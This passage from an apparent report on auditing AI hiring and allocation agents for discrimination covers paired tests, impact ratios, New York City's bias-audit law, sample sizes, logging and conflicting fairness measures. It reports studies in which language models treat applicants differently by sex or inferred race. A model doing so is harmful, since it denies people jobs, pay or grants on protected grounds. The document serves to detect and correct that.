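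A model can also favour a group on one question and disadvantage it on another about the same person. Gerszberg and colleagues found that models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, yet most of the models offered women less money. Averaged over all industries, the pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar, but in consulting one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have shown only the advantage for women.

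Combining groups also hides gaps. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an audit by An and colleagues that used more than 360,000 résumés and found that leading models scored Black men lower and Black women higher. An average for all Black applicants would have combined these opposite effects.

Suppose an agent screens 400 equally qualified people for two kinds of job.

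| Job | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Nursing | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 1.00 |

US employment law protects individuals, so the employer cannot offset the harm to the ten women who lost sales interviews with the benefit to the ten who gained nursing interviews. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer defended a test that screened out Black candidates by showing that enough Black candidates were eventually promoted. The Supreme Court rejected that defense.

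### Why the direction does not matter in US law

Gao and colleagues argue that a screener that favours Black or female candidates fails the basic requirement of equal treatment, even though some people may see a small advantage for these candidates as a welcome counterweight to human recruiters. They are right on this point under Title VII, since *Ames* confirmed that white, male and heterosexual workers can sue on the same terms as anyone else. An affirmative action plan might justify a preference, but a preference that a model picked up in training is not part of such a plan, because nobody identified an imbalance to correct or set limits on the harm to others.

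Most of the gaps in these experiments are too small to violate the four-fifths rule. If an agent interviews 50% of Black candidates and 47% of equally qualified white candidates, the impact ratio is 0.94, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8. But among 10,000 white candidates, about 300 would miss an interview because of their names. They would most naturally claim disparate treatment, and the outcome may depend on whether the court requires that a person intended the difference.

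Here too, an employer that finds such a gap is safer hiding every candidate's name from the agent than adding points to white candidates' scores. But hiding names works only if nothing else in the file reveals a candidate's group.

### Attributes the file does not state

Karvonen and Marks tested this by removing names from résumés and adding a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The colleges included Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and region, but the edit that removed race from the models' activations also shrank this gap, which suggests that the models were inferring race.

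Derek Mobley's case against Workday raised the idea that software can infer race from a Morehouse degree. The experiment supports that idea, but it found the opposite preference to the one he alleges. It tested general-purpose models, not Workday's tools, so it cannot show how those tools treated him.

An agent that infers an applicant's group will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the relief agent deducts 5 points from everyone on the north side of the city because it associates the area with group B. Of the 400 applicants from B, 280 live there, as do 120 of the 600 from A. The agent therefore penalises 120 members of A as if they belonged to B, and does not penalise the 120 members of B who live elsewhere. The average deduction is 3.5 points for B and 1 point for A. An auditor who compares the two groups would find a gap of 2.5 points, half the deduction made from each northern applicant. A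 paired test that changes only the address would show the full 5-point deduction.

In the US, whether the law protects someone from discrimination based on a mistaken guess depends on the statute. The Americans with Disabilities Act expressly protects people whom an employer regards as having an impairment. If an agent wrongly infers a serious illness from an applicant's employment gap and rejects them for it, the applicant can bring a claim even though they were not ill. Title VII has no equivalent clause. It forbids discrimination because of "such individual's race", and some trial courts have read those words to exclude a person whom the employer mistook for a member of the group. Other courts and the EEOC disagree.

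The broader reading makes more sense. An employer that rejects a white applicant because it believes the applicant is Black is acting on race just as much as if it had guessed correctly. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about free speech in *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), where a police officer was demoted because his superiors mistakenly believed he supported a mayoral candidate. The Court held that he could sue despite their mistake, because the claim depended on their reason for demoting him. It has not applied that reasoning to Title VII. A claimant challenging an agent's decision would also have to show that the agent made such a guess, which its written explanation is unlikely to mention.

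The EU directives forbid discrimination "on grounds of" an attribute but do not expressly mention mistaken assumptions. German law expressly covers discrimination by someone who only assumes that the other person has the attribute. The *CHEZ* judgment supports the same reading for ethnic origin across the EU, since it let a shopkeeper who was not Roma rely on the ban.

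## New York City's bias audits and the checking of open-ended agents

Researchers ran the paired tests described so far voluntarily, but New York City requires employers to commission tests. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, although the employer doesn't have to offer one. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

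The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if it produces a "simplified output", such as a score, tag or ranking, and the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight.

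### How the audit computes its ratios

If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios, as in the 1978 federal guidelines, separately by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In DCWP's example, a résumé screener selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. An employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose an agent scores 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, and half of each group scores above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, of whom 80 belong to A and 20 to B, the interview rates are 13.3% and 5%, a ratio of 0.38.

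Small groups make the ratios unstable. DCWP's example of a tool that scores "culture fit" has 168 applicants, including four men who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Three of the four score above the median, and their 75% rate ties for the highest of any group. If the fourth had too, their rate would be 100%, and the ratio for white men would drop from 0.47 to 0.35. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%.

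The groups come from a form on which US employers report the race and sex of their workforce to the EEOC. The EEOC has proposed ending that reporting (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026), so the city may have to define its own categories.

The audit covers only disparate impact by race and sex. It leaves out age and disability, two of the grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday, and does not test whether the tool predicts job performance. The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although a rejected applicant might use the figure in a suit under Title VII.

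### What researchers and the comptroller found

Few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, researchers who checked 267 employers found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool fits the law's definition. An outsider therefore cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no covered tool, and Wright and colleagues named their paper *Null Compliance* (2024) after this problem.

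Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of 386 ratios were above that threshold. The two results are compatible because a full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would include at least one low ratio. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing men with women overall.

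The data behind the audits were often poor. An auditor should normally use records of the tool's real decisions, but may pool them from several employers. A reader then can't tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted reports on HireVue's tools that appeared to contain some of the same results. An auditor may use test data if there are too few real decisions. One auditor who did so had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the audit provided no information about the tool.

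In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 known members of group A (40%) and 108 of 300 known members of group B (36%), a ratio of 0.90, and another 200 applicants did not state their group. If all 200 belong to B, its selection rate is between 108/500 and 308/500, depending on how many of them the tool selected, and the ratio is between 0.54 and 1.54. Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios in the audits could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same demographic make-up as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

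The city did little to enforce the law in its first two years. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, criticized the city's enforcement in a December 2025 review. DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

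Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding violations that no one has complained about. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. Stricter enforcement now looks more likely. DCWP has a new commissioner, more staff and a data analysis division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies in November to list their automated hiring tools.

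### One tool, one decision, one pool

This kind of audit would not work for an open-ended agent even if enforcement improved. It relies on four assumptions that hold fairly well for a résumé screener.

| Assumption | Résumé screener | Open-ended office agent |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | The same model scores every applicant | The agent may write a new scoring rule for each task |
| One decision | Interview or rejection | Many small choices, such as whom to remind about a missing form |
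| A known pool | Everyone who applied | Anyone the agent could have found |
| Recorded groups | Applicants fill in a form | Often no record |

An agent might rank interns one day, divide a training budget the next, and choose which late-paying customers get more time the day after. An annual audit of the intern ranking would not cover how the agent treated the customers. If the agent wrote the scoring rule for the budget just before using it, there would be no past decisions under that rule to audit.

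Deciding whom to count is a harder problem. DCWP defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, so the audit doesn't count people whom a recruiting agent finds online or fails to find. Suppose the agent can search the public profiles of 7,000 men and 3,000 women. It opens 400 men's profiles and 100 women's, then writes to 80 men and 20 women. Among the people whose profiles it opened, it wrote to 20% of each sex, a ratio of 1.00. Among everyone it could have found, it wrote to 1.14% of the men and 0.67% of the women, a ratio of 0.58. An audit of only the final choice would miss this gap, which arose when the agent chose which profiles to open.

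### Seven steps for checking an agent

A developer doesn't know in advance what tasks an agent will be given, so they have to check how it handles any task that allocates something. They can divide this work into seven steps, each of which reveals something different.

| Step | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Identify tasks that allocate something | Which tasks need checking |
| Find the law that applies | The protected attributes and any exceptions |
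| Check instructions for group weights | Disparate treatment that someone asked for |
| Run paired tests | Different treatment that nobody asked for |
| Log inputs, tool calls and outcomes | Where in a task a gap arose |
| Monitor outcomes by group | Disparate impact |
| Review and repair | Whether the gap has a justification or a better alternative |

In EU terms, the instruction check and paired tests look for direct discrimination, and monitoring looks for indirect discrimination. US lawyers disagree about whether unintended differences in treatment count as disparate treatment, but a developer needs to know about those differences either way.

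A task allocates something if its result changes who gets a scarce good, on what terms or how soon. This may not be obvious from the wording of a request. For example, "Tidy this spreadsheet and delete incomplete rows" is a selection decision if each row represents an applicant. To identify such tasks, the developer can have a second model classify each request, and can also monitor when the agent accesses systems that hold applications or make payments.

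Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 200 allocate something. If the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it correctly flags 190 requests, wrongly flags 196 and misses ten. These errors are acceptable if a flag only starts a more detailed log, but they would be a nuisance if every flag stopped the agent until a person approved the request.

The developer usually cannot work out alone which law applies, because that depends on the customer. A request to rank people by need falls under the Equal Protection Clause if a city is giving out grants, under the Fair Housing Act if a landlord is choosing tenants, and under national laws based on EU directives if the user is a German employer. The customer should therefore record what kind of organisation it is, what it allocates and where the affected people live. If the record is incomplete, the agent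 can ask before it ranks anyone.

The agent should not act on a request to "put women first" unless the customer has recorded a legal basis for it. A nonprofit lender might cite the written plan of a special purpose credit programme, and a European employer might cite a tie-break rule that national law allows. The record should name the person who approved the preference, the group, the size of the preference, its end date and the grounds for departing from the preference. A lawyer should judge whether the basis is sound, because an agent that accepts any confident citation provides no protection. If no basis is recorded, the agent can leave out the preference and finish the rest of the task.

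A search for words such as "women" or "Black" would wrongly flag requests for monitoring, such as checking whether women are rejected more often, and requests for outreach, such as advertising at more women's colleges. It would also miss "prefer digital natives", which is likely an age preference even though it doesn't mention age. The check also has to catch targets, since an agent told to make sure that group B gets at least 70 grants may add a weight for B without being told to.

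### Paired tests, and how many

Paired tests need to resemble the real task closely, because Karvonen and Marks found gaps between groups that appeared only when they added ordinary details about a company. The tester should use the customer's own prompt and documents and let the agent carry out the whole task, with copies of its tools that cannot send real letters or money. The tests should signal a person's demographic group through details such as addresses, colleges and memberships as well as names.

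Before trusting a test that finds no gap between groups, the tester should check that it can detect one. Morla and colleagues did this by planting a large known bias in their data and confirming that their method recovered it. They also keep some of their cases secret and mark the public ones, so that they can tell if a model has seen the test during training. Their benchmark costs less than ten dollars per model to run, so cost is not a good reason to skip such tests, although testing a long task with many tool calls would cost more.

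Paired tests also need far fewer cases than a comparison of real applicants. Suppose an agent selects 20% of group A and 18% of group B. The number of people needed in each group to detect that difference is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The constant 7.85 reflects two common standards: a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap, and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With rates of 0.20 and 0.18, n is 7.85 × 0.3076 / 0.0004, or about 6,000 per group. The tester needs 12,000 people in all.

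In a paired test, only the pairs with different decisions carry information about the gap. Suppose the agent selects only the A version in 3% of pairs and only the B version in 1%. The difference is again two percentage points, but the number of pairs needed is

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

where b is 0.03 and c is 0.01. That gives 7.85 × 0.0396 / 0.0004, or about 780 pairs. The tester would expect about 23 pairs to favour A and 8 to favour B. The pairs need so few cases because both versions have the same qualifications, so differences between people cannot obscure the effect of the group signal.

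Testing an erratic agent takes more pairs. If the agent gives different answers in 15% of pairs, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the tester needs about 2,900 pairs to detect the same two-point gap. The pairs also need to come from many different files, because a result from 780 pairs made by putting new names on 20 résumés may hold only for those 20.

### The problem of repeated testing

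Testers may run many tests on an agent that does many tasks, and each test has its own chance of a false alarm. A tester who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if the agent treats everyone alike. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by 20 and require each result to be significant at 0.25%. This stricter threshold raises the sample needed from 6,000 to about 11,500 people per group, or from 780 to about 1,480 pairs.

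Testing the same data repeatedly has a similar effect. If a company adds new decisions each month and tests the running total ten times at the 5% significance level, its chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. To limit false alarms, it can fix the test dates in advance and use a stricter level for each test, or treat an early alarm only as a reason to run a fresh test.

Repeating a test can also hide a real gap. A test with 80% power misses the gap one time in five. If a company runs five such tests and publishes only the best result, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one that misses the gap. Gerchick and colleagues cite a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or model with the most flattering numbers. Writing down each planned test before running it and keeping every result guards against this.

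### Logs and outcomes

A useful log records the instructions, the model version, the documents the agent read, every tool call, the result for each person and any change a human made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for such a chain from source data to final effect, and calls for an entry each time one agent hands work to another. The log should record what the agent did as well as its stated reasons, since those reasons can leave out the effect of a group signal.

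With such a log, an auditor can find the step where a gap began. Suppose the log of the original relief round, with its ratio of 0.50, shows that the agent first closed every file with a missing document. That left 570 files from A (95%) and 320 from B (80%), a ratio of 0.84. The agent then ranked the remaining files, and 150 of A's (26.3%) and 50 of B's (15.6%) won a grant, a ratio of 0.59. Multiplying 0.84 by 0.59 gives the overall 0.50. Both steps contributed to the gap, the ranking more than the document check. The auditor could also use the logged tool calls to check whether the agent had sent reminders to both groups equally often.

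Counting real outcomes by group can uncover disparate impact that paired tests miss. The auditor has to choose the pool before counting. Otherwise, the auditor could pick whichever of the recruiting agent's two ratios, 1.00 or 0.58, looked better.

An audit of a single round of grants can reliably detect only large gaps between groups. If two groups have 600 and 400 applicants and about 20% are selected, the gap in selection rates must be about seven percentage points or more for the auditor to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it. The city can detect smaller gaps by combining several rounds, provided the agent and its instructions stay the same.

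### Fairness measures that conflict

The auditor must also decide what to compare, because the common measures of fairness can conflict. For example, an employer's agent might screen 1,000 people, where half of those in group A but only a quarter of those in group B could do the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 300 of 600 (50%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Selected | 300 of 600 (50%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
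| Qualified people among those selected | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Selected people among the qualified | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Selected people among the unqualified | 60 of 300 (20%) | 20 of 300 (6.7%) |

The agent selects the same share of qualified people from each group, and the people it selects are equally likely to be qualified in either group. Yet the impact ratio is 0.50, and the agent is three times as likely to select an unqualified member of A as an unqualified member of B.

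No adjustment can make all of these rates equal. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that they are tied together by the base rate, which is the share p of a group that is qualified:

false selection rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

Here v is the share of selected people who are qualified, and s is the share of qualified people who are selected. If v and s are the same in both groups but p differs, the false selection rates must differ, unless the agent never selects an unqualified person. Equal selection rates cause a different conflict. If the employer selects 40% of each group, at least 60 of the 160 people it selects from B will be unqualified, while all 240 from A could be qualified.

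A tester therefore can't demand that an agent be fair by every measure. In US employment law, the selection rate comes first because plaintiffs use it to show a disparity. The other rates bear on the employer's defence that its method identifies people who can do the job. But those rates depend on an accurate record of who is qualified, and prejudiced supervisors may have distorted that record. The employer should check the record and choose its measures before it sees which measure favours its agent.

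### Hiding the group from the agent

The simplest protection against disparate treatment is to keep group data away from the agent. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) examines what happens when this kind of concealment succeeds completely. It describes an AI agent that shops for someone, pays with a single-use card and has the goods sent to a parcel locker. A retailer that cannot identify the buyer cannot charge her more because of her race or neighbourhood.

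The same secrecy removes the evidence needed to prove discrimination. To show disparate treatment, a buyer would need to identify a similar buyer from another group who got a better deal, but all the buyers look alike. To show disparate impact, she would need to know how each group fared, and the retailer has no such records. US courts also dismiss complaints that lack specific facts, so her case may end before she can demand evidence. Mukherjee and Chang add that people who can't afford such an agent would remain exposed.

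Part of this loss is harmless, because a retailer that really knows nothing about its customers cannot treat them differently by race. The loss matters when a neutral rule affects groups differently. If the retailer adds a fee for prepaid cards and one group uses them more, that group pays more, and nobody can measure the difference.

An agent that evaluates applicants must know more about them than that retailer knows about its buyers, because it needs their work histories, which can reveal a person's group even without a name. Mukherjee and Chang accept that their shopping agent's protection also fails if an address or a device reveals the buyer's identity.

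The employer can still keep the proof, however, by storing group data in a separate file for monitoring, as Article 4a of the AI Act allows for sensitive data under strict conditions. Mukherjee and Chang similarly suggest that providers of shopping agents keep records that only a court could order them to release. A company that collects no group data can still run paired tests, but it loses most of its ability to find disparate impact.

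This separation also prevents the agent from applying a lawful preference. Mukherjee and Chang note that running programmes for disadvantaged groups requires knowing who belongs to those groups. A European employer with a valid tie-break rule could have the agent report which candidates are tied, and a person with access to the separate file could then apply the preference.

### Review and repair

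When a test or a monthly count shows a gap, a reviewer should first confirm it on fresh cases and then use the log to find its source. If the gap appears in paired tests, the remedy is to remove the signal or change the model or prompt. For a gap in real outcomes, the reviewer also needs to know whether the criterion behind it serves the task and whether another criterion would serve it about as well. A company that has already looked for such an alternative knows how strong its case would be in court.

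The company should fix the fault by changing the rule for everyone, and it should do so between rounds, since New Haven got into trouble for changing results after seeing who won. It should then rerun the paired tests, including those for groups that had no gap before. If the fault has already kept people from getting a job or a grant, the company can reconsider their cases under the corrected rule, though this is easier for a relief fund with money left than for an employer that has filled the post.

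### Who can use the results

A company that tests its agent creates evidence that an opponent in a lawsuit may use against it. According to Consumer Reports, the researchers thought this might explain why so few New York employers publish audits. A company's lawyers may conclude that breaking Local Law 144 is less risky than posting figures that a rejected applicant can use in court. A single violation lasting a year could in theory cost about $550,000 in penalties, but the comptroller found that enforcement was weak, so few employers would have expected to pay.

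The federal retreat from disparate impact gives companies another reason to stop auditing. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had been asking for broad audits in recent years. Dubravka Tosic of Berkeley Research Group, who sells this kind of analysis, argued that companies still need the data to defend themselves against private lawsuits and state enforcement. Tosic is right that the Justice Department's opinion cannot stop either.

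California's employment regulations give employers a reason to test automated tools for bias, because evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant both to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. Employers must also keep the data from automated decisions for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) indicates that the state has continued to scrutinise such tools.

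Under the California rule, an employer that tests its tool, finds a gap and promptly repairs it has good evidence of care. If it finds the gap and does nothing, a plaintiff can use the test results to prove that it knew. An employer that never tested is also at a disadvantage, but under New York City's law it would not be if its tool fell outside the law's definition.

Attorney–client privilege is only a partial solution. DLA Piper advises companies to have outside lawyers review their existing audits in confidence, and a judge has let Workday withhold bias tests that its lawyers curated. But an employer that keeps all its tests confidential will probably be unable to show a California court that it tested. It can use confidential reviews only for legal advice and assume that a court will read its routine tests. Before the first routine test, it should decide who must act on a confirmed gap,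 how quickly, and who can take the agent off the task in the meantime.
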